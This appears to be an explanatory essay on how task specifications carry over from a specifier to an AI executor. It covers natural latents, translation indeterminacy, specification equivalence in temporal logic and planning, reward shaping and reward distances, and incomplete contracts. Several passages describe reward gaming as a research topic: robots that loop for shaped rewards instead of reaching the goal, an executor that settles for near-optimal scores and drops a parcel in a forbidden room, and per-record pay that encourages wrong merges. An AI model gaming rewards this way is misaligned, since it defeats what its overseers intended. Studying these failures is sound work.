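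An executor that plans with the specifier's model will repeat that model's mistakes. But a better model may not include the things the specifier cares about. Asking the specifier to choose between actions instead of results doesn't remove the difficulty, because the specifier then has to predict what each action will do. Wentworth points out that a premodern thinker's model of the world might not have included genetic engineering.

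He does expect some concepts to carry over. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells us about others. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that.

### Concepts that are guaranteed to carry over

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give exact conditions under which one agent's concept must be recoverable from another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, and here Alice can be the specifier and Bob the executor. Each has a probabilistic model, Mᴬ or Mᴮ, of at least two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Alice's model explains them with a latent variable Λᴬ, and Bob's with Λᴮ. Two conditions matter:

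- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Once an agent knows Λ, seeing X₁ tells it nothing more about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A *natural latent* meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. A sample from either end of the container gives nearly the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about one sample from the details of the other.

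The translation theorem has two assumptions:

- X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λᴬ under model Mᴬ, and independent given Λᴮ under model Mᴮ;
- the models make the same predictions about the observables: P[X₁, X₂ | Mᴬ] = P[X₁, X₂ | Mᴮ].

Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂. "Guarantee" means that this holds for every latent variable Bob could be using that satisfies the assumptions. The assumptions already include mediation, so the guarantee depends only on whether Λᴬ is redundant.

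Redundancy is enough because once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) must still always agree, since both equal Λᴬ. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so each value of Bob's latent leaves exactly one possible value for Alice's. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. If Alice's latent is a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of each observable alone.

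Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the two are equally likely at the start. Alice's latent Λ is the direction of the coin's bias, and X₁ and X₂ are two separate batches of flips. Mediation holds exactly, because the flips are independent once we know the bias. Redundancy holds only approximately, because a batch can suggest the wrong direction. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall by the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one batch, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of an even choice between two options. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most twice the shortfall.

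| Flips in each batch | Uncertainty left after one batch | Most that can remain given Bob's latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 10 | 0.0027 bits | 0.0054 bits |

Alice starts with one bit of uncertainty, so the guarantee is almost useless with single flips but very strong with batches of ten. Bob doesn't need to think about bias. He might classify the coin by the machine that stamped it, or predict the second batch directly from the number of heads in the first. As long as his model explains how the batches are related, his description almost determines which way the coin is biased.

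Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias can be anything from 0 to 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The latent is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the latent, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair, and the theorem's bound on this uncertainty is about 0.12 bits.

The result is encouraging for de Blanc's temperature-controlling agent. A quantum model that explains why separate parts of the gas give the same reading must contain enough information to recover the temperature, even if the model doesn't include atoms.

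Whether "person" can be translated between the agents depends on the data. Let X₁ and X₂ be two records that the same customer left at different times. If each record has a full name and a date of birth, either one nearly determines who the person is. If each has only an email address that a couple shares, neither record shows which partner left it, so redundancy fails. An executor could explain these records well using households, but no function would recover the person from the household. Giving the executor another field may therefore help more than rewording the request.

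The theorem doesn't specify which function Alice and Bob should use. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. The theorem also helps least with the goals that make the pointers problem hard. A stranger's happiness or the sincerity of a smile often leaves no clear trace in what an executor can observe, let alone a separate trace in each of two places.

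### Do the agents expect the same observations?

The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is demanding, and it fails for the customer table. The executor expects two records with the same email address to describe one person, so their dates of birth should match apart from typing errors. The owner expects some of these pairs to belong to couples. The executor and owner can discover this disagreement without sharing the concept of a person. Before merging anything, each could predict how many of the 55 pairs with a shared email address have different dates of birth. The executor would say almost none, and the owner might say ten.

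Approximate agreement isn't always enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, gives a counterexample in which a message of one million random bits is sent over a communication channel. Alice is almost certain that the channel works, so she expects the received message to be identical to the one sent. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and expects unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰, or one in 10¹⁵. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of predictions, puts them only about 50 bits apart. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he sees no connection between what is sent and what arrives.

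The post considers whether the measure is at fault, and some readers replied that the two agents really do have very different views of the world. That seems right, since giving someone's view one chance in 10¹⁵ is strong disagreement in any ordinary sense. The disagreement is also easy to resolve, because Bob would be nearly sure that the channel worked after seeing about 60 bits arrive correctly. The example is more worrying for an executor that starts work before seeing any such evidence. Wentworth and Lorell also found a way to construct latents for which approximate agreement does give a bound, but the bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, and they call it mediocre.

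Some evidence suggests that agents converge on similar concepts in practice. Wentworth and Lorell note that children learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning, and that different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that a network's concepts and a person's could in principle have no faithful mapping between them, but doesn't expect this. This evidence doesn't show that a particular concept in a particular language model meets the theorem's conditions. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) says that the literature has too few good examples and connects them too loosely to the mathematics. The standard examples are coins, dice and gases, in which many observations are samples of the same thing. It's much less clear how to check a concept like "customer"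 or "tidy".

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted that there is a correct translation to find. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his best-known example, in which a translator meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "gavagai", and the translator writes down "rabbit". But "undetached rabbit part" fits the evidence equally well, because whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts.

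The translator could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to favour translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" rather than "rabbit part". Quine replied that the words the translator takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case "yes" would fit both translations.

Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, which is a stronger claim than saying we can't find out. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never completely settles a scientific theory either, yet we don't conclude that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that choosing a theory of nature settles the facts about trees but still leaves several translations open. Other critics, including John Searle, argued that Quine's view implies there is no fact about what speakers themselves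 mean, which is very hard to accept.

Natural latents don't refute Quine, because the theorem concerns only information that can be worked out from either agent's description. "A rabbit is here" and "an undetached rabbit part is here" are true on the same occasions, so each can be worked out from the other. For most tasks, though, the agents need only this kind of information. An executor that understands "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" will still bring a rabbit when asked for a gavagai. If it has reinterpreted only that word, it may bring a single rabbit when asked for two gavagai, counting each ear as one. The rival translation can escape detection only if it also changes the words for counting and sameness so that the executor always behaves as expected, and then the specifier has little reason to mind.

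A married couple with a shared address shows that the executor's reading of "duplicate" differs from the owner's and is wrong, so the email rule is not a case of this kind. Nick Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, argues that indeterminacy comes in degrees and is probably not very high. If so, well-chosen cases should be able to expose most mistranslations.

Quine accepted that translation works in practice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that his translator chooses "rabbit" by assuming that the speaker is rational and sees the world much as the translator does. This assumption is sensible for another human, and perhaps fair for a model trained on human writing, but much riskier for a program that has only processed email addresses.

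## When do two specifications describe the same task?

The shop's owner wants one record per person, but the executor is working towards one record per email address. Comparing the results each specification accepts is more useful than comparing their wording. Wording is weak evidence because people can describe the same work differently or use the same words for different work.

A *behaviour* is one complete way of carrying out a task, including the result. A specification S accepts some behaviours and rejects the rest. If ⟦S⟧ stands for the set of behaviours that S accepts, then

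- S₁ and S₂ are *equivalent* if ⟦S₁⟧ = ⟦S₂⟧;
- S₁ is a *refinement* of S₂ if ⟦S₁⟧ ⊆ ⟦S₂⟧, so that whatever satisfies S₁ also satisfies S₂.

"Deliver the parcel by 12:00" and "deliver the parcel no later than noon" are equivalent. "Deliver the parcel by 11:00" is a refinement of both, because every delivery by 11:00 is also a delivery by noon.

An executor's specification usually only needs to refine the specifier's. If the specifier asks for a delivery by noon and the executor plans for 11:00, meeting the executor's target also meets the specifier's. The executor's version rules out a delivery at 11:30, but this doesn't matter, since an executor can follow only one of the acceptable ways to do a task.

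A refinement can be too strict to be useful. No outcome can satisfy "Deliver the parcel by noon and do not deliver it", so it technically refines every specification, but no executor can carry it out. Refinement is also not enough when someone uses the executor's version to check another agent's work. A check for delivery by 11:00 would reject an 11:30 delivery that the specifier would have accepted.

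### Which environments count?

The results a specification accepts depend on the state the executor starts from. In a table where each customer has only one email address and shares it with no one, "same email" and "same person" pick out the same pairs of records, so both specifications accept the same finished tables. If one customer has two addresses, the executor's "same email" version requires two records and the owner's "same person" version requires one. If a couple shares an address, the executor's version requires one record and the owner's requires two. In both of these cases, neither specification refines the other, because no finished table satisfies both.

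Two specifications are equivalent only relative to a set of environments, and they must accept the same behaviours in every one of them. In the shop where nobody shared an address or had two, the executor's specification was equivalent to the owner's for that week's table, but not for all the tables the shop might have next month.

Whether two specifications count as equivalent therefore depends largely on which environments are in the collection. Very different specifications can be equivalent if it contains only today's table, but hardly any two will be if it contains every conceivable table. The collection should probably contain only the tables that the executor may actually meet, though the specifier and the executor can also disagree about which tables those are.

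### Comparing temporal formulas

The robot's ban on the closed room can be written as **G** ¬in_closed_room ("always not in the room") or as ¬**F** in_closed_room ("not eventually in the room"). Both are true of exactly the same traces. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) uses such pairs in building a benchmark. Its generator first removes formulas that duplicate another's meaning, then adds rewritten versions of the remaining formulas to get several English wordings for the same meaning.

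Quansah and Bonnah count a generated formula φ_g as a correct translation if L(φ_g) = L(φ_r), where φ_r is the reference formula and L(φ) is the set of traces that make φ true. There are infinitely many traces, so a program can't compare them one by one. Tools such as Spot, which Quansah and Bonnah use, work with *automata* instead. An automaton is a diagram of states joined by arrows, which reads a trace one step at a time. Some states are marked, and the automaton accepts an infinite trace if it can pass through marked states infinitely often. The automaton for **G** ¬in_closed_room needs only one state, which is marked and has an arrow back to itself that can be followed while the robot is outside the room. Once the robot goes in, there is no arrow to follow, and the automaton rejects the trace.

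To compare φ₁ and φ₂, the program builds one automaton for φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ and another for φ₂ ∧ ¬φ₁. Each accepts the traces on which its first formula is true and the other is false. The program then searches each automaton for a path from the start to a loop that contains a marked state. If neither automaton has such a path, the formulas are equivalent. If either does, the path and the loop describe a trace on which only one formula is true. To check whether φ₁ refines φ₂, the program needs only the automaton for φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂.

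The two versions of the robot's task that differed by a pair of brackets show why the direction matters:

- strict: **F** delivered ∧ **G** ¬in_closed_room
- loose: **F** (delivered ∧ **G** ¬in_closed_room)

Every trace that satisfies the strict formula also satisfies the loose one, so the strict formula refines the loose one. The program also finds a trace that satisfies only the loose formula, in which the robot crosses the closed room, delivers the parcel and then waits at the desk. If the specifier meant the loose version and the robot planned from the strict one, the worst result would usually be an unnecessary detour. The robot might break the ban if it planned from the loose version when the specifier meant the strict one. A score based on equivalence counts both translations as wrong, so Quansah and Bonnah's figure of 27.8% could leave out some formulas that an executor could safely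 follow.

Running the robot is a weaker test than comparing automata. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) describes two kinds of property that linear temporal logic formulas can express, *safety* (nothing bad ever happens) and *liveness* (something good eventually happens). Ten minutes of driving can reveal that the robot's formula lacks the ban on entering the closed room, but no finite run can show that it lacks the requirement to eventually deliver the parcel, because the robot might still deliver it later.

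The comparison also covers traces the robot could never produce, such as one where it jumps between floors. To compare the formulas for one building, the program has to add a model of the building and search only the traces the model allows. If the closed room is on a floor the robot can't reach, the ban makes no difference, so the strict and loose formulas are equivalent for that building.

### When logical equivalence is too easy

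Two mathematical statements can be logically equivalent even if they have nothing to do with each other. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi et al., 2026) studies translations of mathematical statements into Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A translation P can be tested by asking an automated prover to prove that P holds if and only if a trusted version Q holds, but if both are theorems, the prover can prove each one separately and conclude that they are equivalent. By this test, "2 + 2 = 4" would count as equivalent to "there are infinitely many primes".

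The definition in terms of behaviours avoids this result if the task is to prove the statement. The behaviours are then proofs, and a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 does not show that there are infinitely many primes. We can't distinguish the two statements by when they are true, because theorems are true in all circumstances.

Li and colleagues instead audit how the prover got from one statement to the other. Earlier methods restricted the prover and checked that each proof named the other statement. Their programs inspect the full proof that Lean checks, not the script of commands that produced it. The audit accepted none of 104 non-equivalent pairs. It raised the share of 407 equivalent pairs recognised from 65.4% to 81.1%, still missing about 77. When deciding whether a translation is faithful, missing an equivalent pair is probably a better error than accepting a non-equivalent one.

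All these tests need a trusted reference, but a specifier who already had one would not need a translator. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) avoid the need for a reference by translating three times. A model turns a statement into a formula, the formula back into words, and those words into a second formula. A formal tool then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tested this method with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on rules from the Texas transport and wildlife codes. With their full repair system, rules that failed the check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning, by an automatic measure, as rules that passed.

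The check is good at finding unstable translations but can miss a stable mistake. If a model turns "remove the duplicate customers" into a rule about email addresses, the back-translation will mention email addresses, and the second formula will match the first even though both are wrong.

### Comparing planning problems

Text comparison works badly for planning problems because people can write the same goal in many ways. Balyo and colleagues accepted a translated goal automatically if it matched a reference exactly, and otherwise had an expert judge it. Expert review is manageable for a few dozen goals but not for thousands.

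Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, automated the comparison. Under their definition, two problems with the same rules of action are equivalent if a one-to-one renaming of their basic facts turns one problem into the other. The renaming must carry over the possible states, the actions, the initial state and the set of goal states. Since both problems use the same domain file, the program only has to match the objects. It works as follows:

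1. It draws each problem as a graph, with a node for each object, a node for each fact, and links from each fact to the objects it concerns.
2. It adds to each goal every fact that is true in all the goal states that can be reached from the start.
3. It looks for a matching of the objects that makes the two graphs identical.

The second step handles goals that leave out implied facts. Suppose a robot arm must stack three blocks, and one person writes the goal as "red on blue, and blue on green". Another person adds that green is on the table, that nothing is on red, and that the arm is empty. With only three blocks, the short goal already guarantees these extra facts, so the problems are equivalent. With a fourth, yellow block, green might be on yellow, or the arm might be holding yellow. The long goal is then a refinement of the short one, and the problems are no longer equivalent.

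For a request such as "build a tower three blocks high", where any blocks will do, the program compares the initial states and the goals separately. This lets it accept a tower made of different blocks.

Zuo and colleagues generated 145,918 pairs of English descriptions and planning problems, then had GPT-4o translate the descriptions in the test portion into planning files. A planning program could read 96.1% of the files and solve 94.4% of them, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference problem. For most of the solvable files, an executor would have carried out a valid plan for a different problem from the one described. The best model they tested, a version of Gemma 2 27B trained on the dataset, produced equivalent files 34.2% of the time.

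Misreading the descriptions explains only part of this gap. A significant share of the errors occurred because models used another version of the domain, probably from their training data, instead of the domain file in the prompt. In particular, they added object types to domains that had none, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored types.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored much higher than GPT-4o on Planetarium, partly because their test conditions were easier. Rosa and colleagues let these two models revise rejected files and used 60 problems per run, while GPT-4o had one attempt at each problem in a much larger test set.

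It's harder to say how well models do in other domains, because the equivalence test covers only three simple ones. Somebody has to program its second step separately for each domain. For the rest, Rosa and colleagues had only their stricter test, which compares the listed objects and facts and would reject the long version of the three-block goal as a match for the short one.

*PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that Planetarium also takes the domain file as given, so it can't assess a model that has to write the action rules itself. *D-VAL* (2021) compares such rules, using a planner and a solver for logical constraints to decide whether two domain files are functionally equivalent. Its tests covered 13 domains from planning competitions and modified versions of them, but had not yet included domains of industrial size.

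Refinement applies to the goal of a planning problem but not to its initial state, which describes the world and can't be stricter in the same sense. A goal that is stricter than the specifier's may be harmless. But if the file lists the parcel in the wrong room, the plan will probably fail, however carefully the goal is written.

### Changing a reward without changing the task

A reward function scores behaviour instead of accepting or rejecting it. To compare reward functions as specifications, we can treat each one as accepting its *optimal policies*, which are the policies with the highest expected return. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. Its *return* is the total reward it earns, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

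People often want to change a reward function to make learning easier. A robot that earns a reward only at its goal may wander for a long time before it finds out that the goal exists, so a programmer might add rewards for progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions leave the optimal policies unchanged. The programmer chooses a *potential* Φ, which gives each state a number, and adds

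F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. This is *potential-based shaping*.

One example is a chain of three states, s₀, s₁ and the goal, with γ = 0.9. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and Φ is 0.5 at s₁ and 0 elsewhere.

| Move | Original reward | F | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ → s₁ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| s₁ → goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |
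| Return from s₀ | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0 | 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 |

The robot now earns something on its first move, but the return is still 0.9. The early payment is an advance that the robot gives back when it leaves s₁. The same happens on any path. When we add up F with the discount, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and after T steps only the two ends remain:

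γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows. The second is the same for every policy that starts at s₀. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. If the task stops at the goal, Φ(goal) should be zero. With Φ(goal) = −2, the trip along the chain would have a return of −0.72, and the robot would get a higher return by staying away from the goal.

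Now suppose the programmer gives a reward of 0.5 for every arrival at s₁, and the robot can go back from s₁ to s₀. Going straight to the goal returns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. Moving back and forth between s₀ and s₁ forever returns 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.63. The robot now earns more by never reaching the goal, so the added reward has changed the task. With potential-based shaping, the robot would lose 0.5 each time it went back, and the discounted gains and losses would cancel. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward design to additions that were not based on a potential.

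Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the optimal policies. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that potential-based shaping is the only kind of addition guaranteed to preserve them without further assumptions about the environment. Other additions can preserve them in particular environments, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out every change that does so for a given task.

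Equivalent rewards can still affect a learning executor differently. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial estimates of each action's value already include the potential. Shaping can therefore guide where a learner explores. If two learners start with the same estimates, only one receives shaping rewards, and both stop early, one may reach the goal while the other is still wandering, although both had the same task.

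### Agreeing only on the best behaviour

Two reward functions can share an optimal policy but rank the other outcomes differently. In an example from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), the user ranks three states A > B > C and the agent ranks them A > C > B. The agent does what the user wants as long as it can reach A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

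This can also happen in an unchanged environment if the executor is imperfect. Suppose the office robot can leave the parcel at the front desk, in the store room or in the closed room, and the two agents score these results as follows.

| Where the parcel ends up | Specifier's score | Executor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Front desk | 10 | 10 |
| Store room | 0 | 0 |
| Closed room | −100 | 9.9 |

Both reward functions give the front desk the highest score. But many programs stop searching when they have found something close to the best score. A robot that settles for 99% of the maximum may leave the parcel in the closed room, which loses 0.1 points under its own reward function and 110 under the specifier's. If we compared only optimal policies, we would judge the two reward functions equivalent.

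Specifications that only accept or reject behaviours have a similar weakness, because they treat small and large violations alike. Two agents can write specifications that accept the same behaviours and still disagree strongly about which failures are tolerable. If the executor sometimes fails, the agents need to agree on how to rank behaviours as well as on which ones are acceptable.

Shaping passes this stricter test because it changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount. Skalse and Abate showed that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if they differ only by shaping, positive scaling, and redistributing an action's reward among its possible outcomes without changing the average.

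### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

A reward function learned from human data will almost never be exactly equivalent to what people want, so researchers also measure how far apart two reward functions are. Comparing their values directly is misleading, because doubling every reward changes the values without changing the ranking of behaviors. Two reward functions with values close to zero can also have nearly the same values but rank behaviors in opposite orders.

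Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC, first puts each reward function into a standard form that removes shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state drawn at random, and E is the average over them. If shaping lowers the reward for every move out of s by some amount, R(s, a, s′) and the average that the formula subtracts both fall by that amount, so the change cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen range of moves and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite ones. Computing it doesn't require knowing where actions lead.

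Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on *regret*, which is the return the specifier loses, by its own reward, when the executor follows the policy that is best for the executor's reward. The loss is at most

16K‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the specifier's reward, and K measures how well the chosen range of moves covers the ones that the optimal policies make. As D approaches zero, so does the loss, even in an environment nobody has tested. But the limit can be very loose. With 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and a uniform choice of moves, K can be as high as 400, and the distance is multiplied by 64,000 times the size of the reward. The limit also covers only optimal policies, so it doesn't protect the specifier from the robot that settles for 99%.

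EPIC also includes moves that can't happen, because it draws states independently of one another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this evaluates a learned reward outside the data it was trained on, where its values are unreliable. A reward model trained without examples of a robot passing through a wall may assign any number to that move, and the number affects the distance. The paper's own distance, DARD, uses information about which moves are possible.

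*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions that take the environment fully into account. A STARC distance removes shaping and harmless redistribution of reward among an action's possible results, scales each reward function to a standard size, and then measures how far apart the two are. The distance is zero exactly when both reward functions rank all policies the same way in that environment.

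STARC distances also limit the specifier's loss from above and below. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the specifier's reward. If the executor's reward rates π₂ at least as high as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ costs the specifier at most

U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d

where d is the distance, U is a constant, and the bracket is the gap between the best and worst returns available. This holds for *any* two policies, including poor ones. In the other direction, there is always some pair of policies for which the loss is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d, for another positive constant L. So a large distance means that a serious loss is possible. How much a particular distance tells the specifier still depends on the sizes of U and L.

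EPIC has no such lower limit. Gleave and colleagues explain that no distance could have one in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference and all policies are equally good. STARC avoids this problem by measuring a separate distance for each environment. Skalse and colleagues also criticise EPIC's upper limit, because the size of a reward function can be large even when the gap between the best and worst policy is tiny, so a loss that is small relative to that size may be nearly everything the specifier could have gained.

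In small random environments, the basic STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret across 49,152 pairs of rewards, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. For a simulated robot arm, the researchers could only estimate the distance from samples. The estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.90, although the true distance was zero. The rewards still came out in the expected order, with the opposite reward furthest away at 1.71. The estimate was therefore useful for ranking candidates, but not for showing that two rewards set the same task.

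Skalse and colleagues don't consider the dependence on the environment a serious limitation, since a program can sample moves from whichever environment is relevant. That seems right when the specifier knows where the executor will work. But if the executor may be moved to a different building, EPIC's independence of the environment has some value despite its weaker guarantees.

### Tasks that no reward function captures

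Comparing reward functions assumes that the specifier could write its task as one. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate the task that a specifier has in mind from the reward used to convey it, and allow the task to be any of the following:

- a set of acceptable policies;
- an ordering over policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- an ordering over *trajectories*, which are particular sequences of states and actions.

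For each kind, they prove that some tasks have no *Markov reward*, a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on what happened earlier. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction".

Suppose the office robot patrols a ring-shaped corridor and may go clockwise or anticlockwise, as long as it never turns back. If both patrols are optimal, then both directions are best actions at every point on the ring. A robot that goes clockwise at one door and anticlockwise at the next therefore always takes a best action, so its policy is also optimal, even though it shuttles between the two doors for ever. No Markov reward based on the robot's position can make both patrols optimal without making the shuttling optimal too.

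*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general condition. A set of policies can be the optimal set for some Markov reward only if it contains exactly the policies that choose from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. The patrol task doesn't meet this condition because the choice at one door has to match the choice at the others. The temporal formula **G** clockwise ∨ **G** anticlockwise can express the task. A reward function can too if the robot's state includes the direction of its first move, since the reward can then penalise any move in a different direction. But recording more history in the state gives the executor many more situations to learn about.

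Some of the inexpressible tasks matter less than others. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, the sole acceptable policy differs from a forbidden one only in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) analyses this case and treats a preference between policies as a preference between the outcomes they produce. The two policies here produce identical outcomes, so a specifier who cares about outcomes would have no reason to distinguish them.

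A program can determine whether a reward exists for a given task in a given finite environment. For a set of acceptable policies, it calculates how often each policy visits each state, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then uses linear programming to search efficiently for a reward that gives the acceptable policies equal returns and these other policies lower ones, and returns one if it exists. Abel and colleagues ran the program on randomly chosen tasks in small environments. In nearly every condition they tried, some tasks could not be expressed by any reward. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

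Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A specifier that doesn't know which environment the executor will work in may therefore be unable to write an adequate reward, even if it could write one for each environment separately.

These results rule out equivalence, but an executor may need only refinement. A reward of 1 for each clockwise move and 0 for each anticlockwise move makes the clockwise patrol the only optimal policy. That policy is acceptable, so the reward refines the task, although it doesn't capture all of it. That omission becomes a problem if builders fit a one-way door that the robot can pass only anticlockwise. The specifier would accept an anticlockwise patrol, but it earns the robot nothing. The robot instead moves back and forth on one side of the door, because that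 earns a point every second move.

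## What should the executor do about what the specification leaves out?

The programmer who rewarded the patrol robot for moving clockwise didn't know that builders would later install a one-way door. Most specifications have gaps like this, and the executor is often the first to find them. It can follow the specification literally, infer what the specifier would have wanted, or ask.

### Open and closed delegation

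Falcone and Castelfranchi call a delegation *closed* when the specifier gives every elementary action, and *open* when it gives only an abstract action or a result. For example, "Merge record 14 into record 522 and keep the newer address" is closed, while "Remove the duplicate customers" is open because the executor has to find the duplicates and decide how to combine them. A specifier can also leave the timing open, as in "clean the table if it needs it".

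An executor that accepts an open task also takes on work the request doesn't mention, such as searching for a plan and choosing between alternatives. The owner and the executor may disagree about how much of this work there is. For example, an owner who thinks "duplicate" has only one meaning will believe the request left almost nothing to decide.

Specifiers sometimes leave tasks open to save effort, or because they lack the skill to say more. But Falcone and Castelfranchi (2000), in *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, argue that some openness is unavoidable, because the specifier usually lacks up-to-date knowledge of the place where the work happens. To give closed instructions for the customer table, the owner would have to list all 60 pairs of duplicates, and finding them is most of the job. Even with the list, the executor would have to notice if a customer changed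 a record halfway through. Falcone and Castelfranchi conclude that a specifier can't both specify a task fully and benefit from the executor's local knowledge. However, an executor with more freedom to solve problems is also more likely to produce something the specifier didn't expect.

### Contracts with gaps

Economists and lawyers have studied the same difficulty in agreements between people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with contracts. A *complete contingent contract* would fix what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world, and economists consider such contracts usually impossible to write. For example, a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

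Some gaps in a contract exist because nobody foresaw the situation, or because writing another clause wasn't worth the effort. Others concern things that a court couldn't verify. The parties may also leave a gap deliberately, expecting to renegotiate when they know more or to let a third party decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find counterparts to most of these reasons in reward design, and conclude that misspecified rewards are predictable and largely unavoidable.

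Adding terms to a specification can make the outcome worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a result from economics: when only some of an agent's duties can be measured, rewarding those may lead the agent to neglect the others. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, for example, may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, a shop that pays for each record removed gives the executor a reason to merge the records of married couples.

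People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply *implied terms*. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and later finds a vase in its path. If its reward depends only on the boxes, it will knock the vase over. A person whose contract doesn't mention the vase will walk around it, because they expect to pay for the damage or lose the job, and might feel ashamed. A general rule against disturbing things wouldn't be enough for the robot, since breaking the vase may be right if the boxes hold medical equipment for injured patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose building executors that can consult the norms of the people around them, instead of carrying a fixed list of values.

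This is a conjecture about what a solution needs. It leaves open how the executor would know the norms and what reason it would have to follow them. A worker follows norms partly because of the threat of punishment. Norms also fill some gaps better than others. Any clerk knows not to delete a customer's only record, but no norm settles which of two phone numbers to keep.

### Doing more than the specifier asked

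An executor that knows the purpose of a task may want to depart from the request. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels of help. Suppose the shop's owner wants to send each customer one catalogue and asks the executor to delete the older record in each duplicate pair.

| Level | What the executor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Does exactly what the specifier delegated | Deletes the older record in each pair |
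| Overhelp | Does more, without changing the specifier's plan | Deletes the older records and corrects misspelt street names |
| Critical help | Achieves the result by a different action | Merges each pair, so that the purchase history survives |
| Critical overhelp | Changes the action and also does more | Merges each pair and corrects the street names |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the specifier overlooked, instead of completing the task | Deletes nothing, because a tax inspector has told the shop to keep its records unchanged |

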